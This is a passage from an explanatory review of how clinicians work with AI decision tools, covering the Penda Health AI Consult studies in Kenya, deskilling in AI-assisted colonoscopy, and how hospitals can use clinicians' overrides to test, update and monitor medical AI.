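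Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, point out that statistical combinations of independent human and AI judgements often beat both. They reanalysed the experiments in the meta-analysis and found that only ten of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants were told the correct answers. Combinations tended to do better in those conditions, especially when the AI also explained its output. No experiment randomised this feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern.

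### Four zones of clinical work

Different rules suit different tasks. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu propose four zones: human-dominant, AI-dominant, hybrid review and disagreement resolution. In a breast screening programme, discussing treatment with a woman who has cancer would be human-dominant. Sorting clearly normal mammograms would be AI-dominant if the programme let the AI's answer stand. Mammograms that both a radiologist and the AI assess would come under hybrid review, and conflicts between their assessments would go to disagreement resolution.

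The deferral rule is a way to draw the boundary between the AI-dominant zone and the others, and to move it when the AI or the clinicians change. It doesn't settle disagreements, which Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, call a particularly thorny issue. A third opinion based on the same image may repeat either reader's error. Getting new evidence is often a better way to resolve a conflict, as when a screening programme recalls a woman for an ultrasound scan.

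### The case for removing routine human review

In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in *JAMA* that the AI-dominant zone should become large. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, claims that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking histories, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. It also argues that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, physicians who check its work will probably make the results worse.

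Simple arithmetic supports the second claim. Suppose an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects half of its 50 errors but also overrides 2% of its correct answers. She gains 25 correct answers and loses 19, so her review helps. If the AI improves to 990 correct answers and her rates stay the same, she gains five and loses about 20, so her review does harm. As the AI improves, a reviewer must wrongly overrule it less often for her review to help.

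Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the essay relies partly on Vaccaro and colleagues, and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physician-AI teams did no better than AI alone. It also cites people's tendency to reject advice from algorithms. But these findings mainly count against letting reviewers override the AI whenever they like. A hospital could respond by removing the reviewer, or by limiting review to the cases where it has been shown to help. Neither MASAI nor PRAIM had a group in which AI read every mammogram alone, so they can't show which option is better.

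The first claim has weaker support. Most of the evidence comes from simulated patients and written cases, as the essay acknowledges. In one exception, a trial in type 2 diabetes, patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies that better diagnoses and plans don't necessarily make patients healthier. He cites a trial in Kenyan clinics where an LLM improved documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. This is a fair objection to replacing clinicians now, but it applies equally to claims that clinicians' review protects patients. Two of the essay's authors also have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

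#### Rare cases

An AI can outperform clinicians on average but do worse than them on unusual patients. Medical Economics notes that in a few recent studies, physicians matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features. Tests may include too few of these patients to reveal a weakness. If an AI makes no errors on 20 patients with a rare disease, its true error rate for that disease could still be as high as about 14%.

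But clinicians have trouble with rare diseases too. Biłyk (2026), in *When One in a Million Matters*, points out that physicians seldom encounter any particular one. Rarity justifies human review only if clinicians do better than the AI on these cases and there is a way to identify the unusual patients. If the AI confidently mistakes a rare disease for a common one, a deferral rule based on its confidence will not refer the case to a clinician.

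#### Changes in the patients or equipment

When researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites without letting it affect care, they found that the data differed enough from the earlier records to require new thresholds. If clinicians had already stopped reading the mammograms that the AI classified as normal, the wrong thresholds could have affected patients before anyone noticed.

Reading a random sample of the mammograms that the AI tags as normal would help, but the sample would contain too few cancers to reveal a problem quickly. At PRAIM's rate of 20 cancers in 154,891, a 5% sample would contain about one detectable cancer. Even if the AI began to miss three times as many, the sample would contain about three, which could still be chance. A sudden change in the share of mammograms that the AI tags as normal would show up much sooner. It would be a good reason to bring back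 human readers until someone had checked the AI, though it wouldn't prove that the AI had become less accurate.

#### Accountability

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" because health care is delivered to people (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Patients may want a person to answer for decisions about them, even if a machine makes fewer mistakes. According to epocrates, regulation and liability also assume a supervising human, and there is no payment category for care without a clinician.

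These are good reasons to keep clinicians involved until someone else has agreed to take responsibility, but weaker reasons to keep asking them to check work in which they will almost never find an error. German radiologists may be answerable for every mammogram that the AI tagged normal, but in PRAIM they typically read each one in 16 seconds and found one cancer in about 7,700.

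## Coaching, performance feedback and skill in daily practice

Even when a rule sends an alert to the right clinician, she still has to act on it, and she may respond differently after three months with a tool than in her first week. Managers can influence her response through coaching and performance feedback. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, used both with a tool called AI Consult, which researchers have studied there twice.

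Primary care in Kenya depends largely on clinical officers, who complete three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship. They treat patients of every age for almost any condition, often with no senior colleague to ask.

### A checker that runs in the background

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* describes two tools that preceded AI Consult. In 2019 and 2020 Penda added reminders for common conditions to its electronic records, using fixed decision trees without AI. Within a year of that change and other quality work, adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, but the reminders covered few conditions. In February 2024 Penda added an LLM that gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button, but clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases and found no unsafe advice, but in many of them the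 clinician had ignored correct advice.

The version in both studies runs automatically. When a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves to another, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before she can continue, but she can leave her decision unchanged.

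Because each check follows the clinician's own entry, AI Consult works in the clinician-first order.

### What clinicians' complaints changed

Much of the tool's design came from clinicians' reactions to it. Penda first ran the check when the patient left the consulting room for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the checks to the individual fields. After that change, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check of half-finished notes, which could produce another red alert. Engineers then stopped acknowledgements from triggering checks.

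Early versions also gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The missing questions were reasonable, but asking and recording all of them would have changed the clinicians' work too much. Penda rewrote the prompt, which defines each colour and gives examples, to relax the threshold for history but keep the red alert for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse. After the launch, clinicians reported further problems in surveys and online meetings, and Penda changed the prompt again so that the LLM would not call for tests that Penda's clinics couldn't perform.

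Penda's staff watched clinicians at work in every clinic and saw that alerts were arriving too late. The delay appeared only in real use, because many clinicians were now using the system at once. Engineers rewrote the code, and the average response time fell to under three seconds.

Clinicians could also give each response a thumbs up or down, and did so for about one in eight. The share of thumbs down fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7% in later weeks. This suggests the changes helped, though clinicians who had given up on the tool may also have stopped rating it. Some complaints remained, including one from a clinician who kept getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything.

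In all this Penda changed the prompt and the software, which is quicker than using clinicians' overrides to retrain a model.

### How many alerts clinicians left unresolved

Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult from 30 January to 18 April 2025. This gave 57 clinicians the tool and left 49 without it. The study covered 39,849 visits according to its abstract, but the counts for the two groups add up to 39,579.

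The software ran in shadow mode for clinicians without access, so Penda could compare the alerts one group saw with those the other group would have seen. Without this comparison, every alert that disappeared would have looked like a success for the tool, including those that disappeared only because the clinician finished writing.

Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the percentage of visits in which the last check of at least one part of the notes was red. If a clinician corrects the problem, the next check will probably be yellow or green, in which case the visit no longer counts toward the rate.

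At the start, the rate was between 35% and 40% in both groups. Clinicians who had received only the initial training were leaving almost as many red alerts unresolved as colleagues who were never shown the alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts and considered them generally good, so it began a campaign to get clinicians to act on them.

Penda chose a peer champion in each clinic, who showed colleagues how to use the tool and coached them weekly. Clinical leaders presented real cases in which acting on a red alert had improved a patient's care. Coaches also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had collected the medicines. Each clinician with the tool received their left-in-red rate and their decile among colleagues, and many were surprised by where they ranked.

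The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The best-performing tenth of clinicians with access went from leaving about 20% of visits in red to leaving none. The clinicians with the highest rates got worse again towards the end, a sign, according to the paper, that they had disengaged.

Penda reviewed five safety incidents among patients whose clinicians did not have the tool. In three of them, the software, running in shadow mode, had produced red alerts that might have prevented the lapse if the clinician had seen them. One of these patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. An infant with low oxygen levels also died in the care of a clinician who had access to AI Consult. The software had recommended giving oxygen, but this was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen, and nobody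 knows whether the clinician saw them.

### Fewer errors in the notes

108 physicians rated 5,666 of the visits from the notes alone, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In visits between 1 March and 18 April, they found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7 to 24) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7 to 18) than those without it. The paper's other figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without.

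AI Consult also made clinicians write more. By the end, a typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A reviewer who sees only the notes may mistake better documentation for better care. This matters most for history-taking, where errors fell by 32%, because an answer the clinician heard but didn't write down counts as a gap. Longer notes are less likely to explain the drop in wrong prescriptions. Two reviewers of the same visit often disagreed about whether there was an error, which adds noise but shouldn't favour either group.

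When Penda called patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the non-AI group. The difference could have been due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. Visits took a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool, compared with 13.0 minutes without it.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, and several of the authors work there. It also selected the physicians who rated the notes.

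### A randomised trial without added incentives

Four days after that study ended, a trial of nearly the same tool began in Penda's 16 clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the research.

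This time the main outcome was treatment failure, which meant that within 14 days a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 to the AI group and 585 to the control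 group. If patients at the first clinic were sicker than average, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which would have been a very large effect for advice that clinicians could ignore. Detecting a fall to 1.5% would require four to five times as many patients.

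Expert reviewers of 2,000 visits again rated the notes as more complete when the clinical officer had the tool, and they also gave higher ratings to the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But there was no clear improvement in the treatment of high blood pressure, malnutrition or suspected malaria, or in how often patients with a fever received antibiotics.

Better plans may have failed to reduce treatment failure because most patients recover anyway and clinicians can't control whether patients buy and take the medicine. Patients' expectations may matter too. In the earlier study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%). If a clinician rightly refuses an antibiotic and the patient comes back dissatisfied, a measure that counts return visits may record good care as a failure.

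### What clinicians did with the red alerts

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and what clinicians did after them.

| Judgement | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Advice mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Advice neutral | 40 |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Clinician followed it partly | 573 |
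| Clinician did not follow it | 232 |
| Clinician's decision justified | 284 |
| Clinician's decision not justified | 716 |

The advice was definitely or mostly sound in 91.8% of cases, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5%. Reviewers considered 28.4% of the clinicians' decisions justified. Even if every decision to follow the advice fully was unjustified, at least 521 of the other 805 decisions were too, which suggests widespread under-reliance on the advice.

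However, the panel judged from the records, and a clinician may have had a good reason that she didn't write down, such as the patient being unable to afford the recommended test. Partial adherence is also hard to interpret. A clinician who adds the missing blood pressure reading but keeps the antibiotic may have ignored important advice or rejected advice that was wrong.

### Why the two studies don't show that coaching works

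The two studies of AI Consult measured different things, but their results were much the same on the outcomes they share. The first found fewer errors in the notes, the trial found better notes, and neither found a clear effect on patients. Together, they don't show that AI Consult helped only when Penda coached its clinicians.

The difference in coaching is also smaller than it seems. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, but Penda's regular audits, peer review and performance feedback continued. Because the trial began in the same clinics four days after the first study, many of the clinical officers had probably taken part in both. If so, some of the trial's control group had recently used AI Consult for eleven weeks, and anything they learned from it would make the trial's two groups more alike.

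A better comparison is between the periods before and after coaching began in the first study. The table shows how much lower the error rate was with AI Consult than without it.

| Errors in | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Three of the four reductions grew. By a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the periods about 4% of the time for history-taking, 7% for treatment and 18% for diagnosis. The fall in the left-in-red rate is too large to be chance. But during the first month Penda also made the alerts faster, more relevant and more reliably visible, and clinicians were getting used to the tool. Any of these changes could have led clinicians to resolve more alerts even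 without coaching.

The rate in the shadow-mode group stayed at 40%, which rules out some other explanations, such as a change in the patients. But this comparison can't separate the effect of coaching from the effect of repairs to the software, because neither could affect clinicians who never saw an alert. Penda would have had to give the improved tool to two groups and coach only one to separate them.

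### When resolving alerts becomes the target

Penda's managers recognised that a high left-in-red rate could mean that clinicians had not seen the alerts, had not read them, or had read them and disagreed. The rate counts all three in the same way. If clinicians missed the alerts, engineers can fix the display, and a coach can help someone who clicks past every pop-up. A clinician who disagrees with an alert may be right.

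Suppose each of 100 visits produces one red alert, and 92 of the alerts are correct and eight are wrong. One clinician follows every alert and leaves 0% of visits in red. A second follows the 92 correct alerts and rejects the eight wrong ones, so she leaves 8% in red despite making no mistakes. A third also leaves 8% in red, because he rejects eight correct alerts and follows the rest, including all eight wrong ones. The ranking puts the clinician who followed every alert first and ties the other two.

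The first study gives some idea of how well the colours match real errors. This table shows how often physicians found an error when the last check was red, yellow or green, with both groups of clinicians combined.

| Last colour | History | Tests | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33% | 29% | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 23% | 33% | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 15% | 31% | 21% | 34% |

For history, diagnosis and treatment, a red rating is associated with a higher risk of error. But in more than half of the cases where a clinician left a diagnosis in red, the physicians found no diagnostic error. For the choice of tests, the colour was not informative about error. A clinician under pressure to lower her rate of red ratings would change her tests as readily as her treatment plan, although there is no evidence that changing the tests would help.

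She could also clear an alert just by changing the notes, because the LLM assesses only what she writes. That is the right response if she examined the patient's chest but forgot to record it, but she would get the same score for recording an exam she never did.

The measure may still have been reasonable for Penda, because clinicians were ignoring mostly good advice, and a crude target can help when the main problem is that people aren't looking at the alerts. The target becomes less useful as adherence rises, because wrong alerts then make up a growing share of those left unresolved.

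A fairer measure would have reviewers judge whether each decision was right, as the trial's panel did. This is hard to do for individual clinicians because, if 8% of red alerts are wrong, a reviewer would expect to find only one or two wrong alerts in a sample of 20, too few to show whether the clinician can spot them. Penda would need either much larger samples or planted errors like those in the reliance drills. It would be easier to broaden the teaching cases, which featured clinicians who had acted on a red alert and could also include some who had been right to reject one.

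### Learning from the alerts

A clinician who corrects the same mistake after every alert may eventually stop making it. To look for this, Penda measured the share of visits in which the first check of any part of the notes was red. That share fell from 45% to 35% during the study among clinicians who saw the alerts. It stayed between 45% and 50% in the shadow-mode group, so the fall can't be due to a more lenient prompt.

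The fall also appeared for history-taking alone and for treatment alone. A warning about the history can prevent a treatment mistake later in the same visit, so fewer first red alerts about treatment could be a side effect of earlier alerts. The result for history-taking is stronger evidence of improvement, because history alerts come first and earlier alerts can't explain it.

The paper claims that clinicians avoided one important initial treatment error for every seven to ten patients, based on a fall of 10 to 15 percentage points in first red alerts about treatment. But this estimate counts every red alert as an error. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended in red and 34% of those that ended in green, so turning a red alert green would avoid an error only about a third of the time. If so, the benefit is closer to one error avoided for every 20 to 30 patients, which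 would still be worthwhile.

Clinicians may have learned medicine, or they may have learned to write notes that the LLM rates well. Even if they learned medicine, they had AI Consult throughout, so the study doesn't show how they would perform if it were switched off. Researchers have studied the effect of removing AI assistance in colonoscopy.

### A fall in unaided detection

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

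Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 as part of a larger trial and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, while doctors got used to the tool.

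The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

A change in attention seems more plausible than such doctors forgetting how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to prompts become less focused and feel less responsible without them. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when AI was on, and another in which readers of mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected help from a computer. This is still deskilling by the usual definition, because unaided performance declined, but it might be easier to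 reverse than a loss of knowledge.

### Whether AI caused the fall

The study compared two periods without random assignment, and other things besides the AI changed between them. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to take other patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The waiting-list patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. Doctors may also have worked faster, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

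The results with AI switched on fit a change in the patients fairly well. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of AI-assisted colonoscopies, which was also below the original 28.4%. A randomised trial had found that this tool raises detection by about 20% in relative terms, so the assisted rate should have been about 34% if neither the patients nor the doctors had changed. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both fall and the assisted rate would stay somewhat higher, as happened. Deskilling could produce the same pattern if doctors also searched less carefully with the tool on.

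Budzyń and colleagues argue from the same figures that randomised trials of these tools may exaggerate their benefit, because the doctors who work without AI in such trials also work with it on other days. In the second period alone, for example, AI appears to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. A trial could avoid this problem by also measuring detection before anyone had used the tool.

Some details of the fall in detection call for caution. Detection fell most at the centres with the highest initial rates, as it would if an unusually good quarter were followed by an ordinary one. That doesn't easily explain the overall drop, since detection fell at all four centres. It fell by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and by 2.9 points among the 14 men, though the men's decline could have been due to chance. Nobody has a good explanation for this difference, and differences between such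 small groups often disappear in later studies. The average number of advanced adenomas detected, the more dangerous kind, did not change, but there were too few to rule out a real decline.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that doctors may have shifted their effort instead of losing skill. With an AI tool detecting polyps, a doctor can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and judging what she finds. They consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply published with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

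### Later evidence from colonoscopy

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of deskilling other than the Polish study. A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no lasting effect. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

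| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither inexperienced nor experienced doctors differed clearly from their starting level. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The equivalent figure in the Polish study was 0.69, so the Norwegian result is evidence against a lasting fall of that size, but a smaller one is still possible. The comparison is approximate because the studies used different measures of detection.

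Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once the tool is gone. That would be reassuring for a hospital that abandons its AI system, but less so for one where the system suddenly fails and the doctors carry on without it.

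The Norwegian study has its own weaknesses. It had no group that never used AI. The inexperienced doctors performed their last-phase colonoscopies, on average, about two years after their first one in the study, so they should have improved with practice anyway, and that improvement could hide some deskilling. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the tool was removed.

Pedersen and colleagues raise the same concern about a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in detection without AI after a hospital introduced the technology. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster, while those who found few did not change significantly. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the study's result a reassuring signal.

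Doctors who learn with AI from the start may differ from those who adopt it after decades of practice. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who learned with an AI tool later performed better on quality measures than conventionally trained ones. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so individual differences between them could easily explain the result.

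### Keeping unaided skill

The Norwegian study comes closest to testing a way of preserving skill, since it measured detection without AI after a long break from using it. Detection was about the same as before, but the study can't show whether the break restored lost skill or whether no skill had been lost.

Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular practice with the AI switched off, either with patients or in simulation. In another letter published alongside theirs, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend AI-free sessions for trainees. Neither group tested the idea, and the Polish study gives reason to doubt it. The doctors in that study already worked without AI in 47% of their colonoscopies after the tool was introduced. If their detection fell because of the AI, frequent unaided practice did not prevent it.

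Practice may need feedback to be effective. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, so that good results with AI can't hide a decline without it. This works for a department, but a single doctor performs too few procedures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before and another 820 after. A doctor who performs ten a week would take more than a year and a half to complete either set. Testing doctors on recorded procedures with known polyps would give an answer much sooner, because every case could contain a polyp, though doctors may concentrate harder when they know they are being tested.

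The timing of the AI's feedback may also matter. In colonoscopy, the marks appear while the doctor is still searching, so she can rely on the software for part of the search. AI Consult comments only after the clinician has committed to a decision, so she practises the whole task every time before getting feedback. This could be why first attempts improved at Penda and may have declined in Poland. But the Kenyan clinicians also had less training and more to learn, and no study has compared the two designs on the same task. The cognitive forcing experiments don't resolve this either, because they measured decisions made with AI, not how well people performed afterwards without it.

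Penda could test whether its clinicians have kept what they learned by switching some who have used AI Consult for several months to shadow mode, which hides the alerts, for a few weeks and counting how often the first check of their notes is red. If the share stays near 35%, the learning has lasted. If it rises back towards 45%, the clinicians were relying on the alerts to keep them careful. Patients would lose the protection of the alerts during the test, so someone other than the treating clinician should watch the hidden alerts and step in when one looks urgent.

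## Using clinicians' corrections to change the system

When clinicians reject an AI system's advice, they may have found a fixable fault. Penda revised AI Consult after its clinicians complained, but complaints come only from people who notice a problem and bother to report it. A more systematic process starts by recording what clinicians did with every output. Experts review a sample, the hospital or vendor decides what to change, and someone tests the change, releases it and monitors the results.

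A brief search found no published account of a hospital taking its clinicians' overrides through this whole loop, though hospitals and vendors have documented parts of it.

### Recording what clinicians did

For each output, the software should log the patient data the AI used, its answer and the version that produced it, including the prompt if the AI is an LLM. The log also needs to show whether the clinician saw the output, what she decided or edited and, if she disagreed, why. The vendor or the hospital's IT staff have to build most of this, because clinicians have no time to keep a second set of notes.

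Only the clinician can supply the reason for an override. A doctor may reject a recommended CT scan because the patient refuses it, or because another hospital did one yesterday. The AI may have judged the patient's symptoms correctly in both cases. But a doctor who has to choose a reason from a menu before she can continue may click the first option. A hospital would probably get better answers by asking for a reason after a random one in ten overrides than by requiring one every time.

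### Why an override is a poor label

AI models learn from examples with labels, which are the answers the model is supposed to give. The clinician's final decision is free and available immediately, but it can be an unreliable label. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the AI was right in 80, and the clinician, after seeing its advice, was right in 76, so 24 of the labels would be wrong.

| Clinician's final decision | AI right | AI wrong |
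|---|---|---|
| Differs from the AI's answer | 10 | 6 |
| Matches the AI's answer | 70 | 14 |

If a model were retrained on her decisions, its training data would have correct labels for six of the AI's 20 errors, but it would keep the other 14 errors and add wrong labels for ten cases the AI had right. The labels would then contain 24 errors, four more than the AI's own answers. Penda's data would probably have the same problem, since reviewers in the randomised trial considered most of its clinicians' responses to red alerts unjustified.

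Overrides are still a good place to look for errors. In the example, the AI was wrong in 38% of the cases where the clinician overrode it and 17% of those where she didn't. However, 14 of its 20 errors were in cases she didn't override, so she left no sign that anything was wrong.

### Expert review

Reviewers therefore need to see accepted outputs as well as overrides. Suppose they check all 16 overrides and a random quarter of the 84 accepted outputs. They find six errors among the overrides and, on average, 3.5 among the 21 accepted outputs. Multiplying 3.5 by four gives an estimate of 14 errors among all accepted outputs and 20 in total, which matches the true number. If they checked only the overrides, they would find six errors and might conclude that the AI was 94% accurate.

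At least two experts should judge each case before seeing the AI's or the clinician's answer, and a third should settle disagreements. At ten minutes per case, two experts would need about 12 hours in total for those 37 cases. If a biopsy result or a later scan is available, it is better than another opinion.

### Choosing what to change

The hospital then has to decide whether to address the errors with a new threshold, a new prompt or a new model. That decision needs to involve a senior clinician from the department that uses the tool and someone who understands how the tool works. If the tool is a commercial product, the hospital may control only the threshold, and the vendor has to make any other change.

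A threshold is easy to change and reverse, and adjusting it makes sense when the tool ranks patients well but flags too many or too few. A new threshold can't teach the tool to distinguish two things it confuses. If an X-ray tool mistakes nipple shadows for nodules, raising the threshold removes the flags on some shadows, but also on any real nodules with equally low scores. The vendor would need to retrain the model on labelled examples of both.

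Rewriting a prompt is quick too, but the new wording can change answers it wasn't meant to. For example, telling an LLM not to recommend tests the clinic lacks might also stop it from suggesting that the patient go to a hospital that has them. If most overrides turn out to be clinicians' mistakes, the AI may not need changing.

### Testing and release

Testers need cases that were not used to design the change. Testing a new prompt on the 20 errors it was written to fix shows only whether it handles those 20. The test must also include ordinary cases that the old version got right, because the change may break some of them.

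A recent vendor test compared two versions of Fibresolve, which reads chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and a breathing measurement, and reverts to the first version's method when the measurement is missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, whose data the developers had kept out of training. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%.

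Either improvement could be due to chance. The researchers set out to show only that the new version was no more than 10 percentage points worse on either measure, and they did. The versions disagreed on about ten patients. The totals imply that the new version corrected about eight of the old one's mistakes and made two new ones. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve. The update came from the company's plan to add more data about each patient, not from clinicians' corrections.

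Testing versions on the same patients makes the comparison fair, but the same patients can't be reused indefinitely. A company that tests one version after another on the same 300 patients will eventually pick one that just happens to work well on those 300.

The released model may also differ from the tested one. Scotland's SPARRA score estimates people's risk of an emergency hospital admission. Its developers trained version 4 in a secure data environment and could not take the trained model out because it might reveal patient information. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, they rebuilt the data processing elsewhere until every input matched, retrained the model and compared its accuracy and calibration with the original's.

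Clinicians need to know when a tool has been updated, because they adapt to how it behaves. A radiologist who has learned to dismiss marks near heart monitor wires may go on dismissing them after an update has fixed the problem. Releasing an update to one department first, and keeping the old version ready to restore, limits the damage if the update makes things worse.

### Monitoring

After release, a hospital can compare how many events a model predicted with how many happened. If a model predicts 50 readmissions and 40 occur, the ratio of actual to predicted events is 0.8. *Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare* describes how Vanderbilt University Medical Center made this comparison for two models in its live records system, one predicting readmission within 30 days and the other suicidal behaviour. The two models drifted in different ways.

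Someone has to look for such drift. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after it reaches the market, points out that the US database of adverse events can't capture gradual decline because it isn't a reportable event.

A ratio of 0.8 means fewer events happened than the model predicted. The model may have overestimated the risk, or staff may have acted on its warnings, and the ratio alone isn't enough to tell which.

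### Outcomes known only for some patients

Hospitals usually learn the true diagnosis only for patients they test or treat, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. As a result, a model trained on their records can learn the wrong patterns even if every record is accurate.

Suppose that 1,000 breathless patients come to an emergency department and 40 have a pulmonary embolism. Doctors scan 200 patients and find 30 of the embolisms. The other ten go undiagnosed among the 800 patients without a scan. Developers who count everyone without a diagnosis as free of embolism would estimate that 3% of patients have one, while those who use only the scanned patients would estimate 15%. The true figure is 4%, and neither method identifies the ten missed patients.

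The missed patients are unlikely to be random. If doctors seldom suspect an embolism in young people, they scan few of them and diagnose few. A model trained on those records then gives young patients low scores, which leads doctors to scan even fewer. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how such errors can perpetuate themselves when research based on diagnosed cases guides later diagnosis. This can happen without AI, but a model can spread the same errors to every hospital that uses it.

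Overrides produce the same gap. If a doctor dismisses a flagged mole and nobody takes a biopsy, her decision is recorded as correct unless the patient comes back with a melanoma. Following up a random sample of untested patients would help, but most of them would go through appointments and tests they don't need.

### How a useful model spoils its own data

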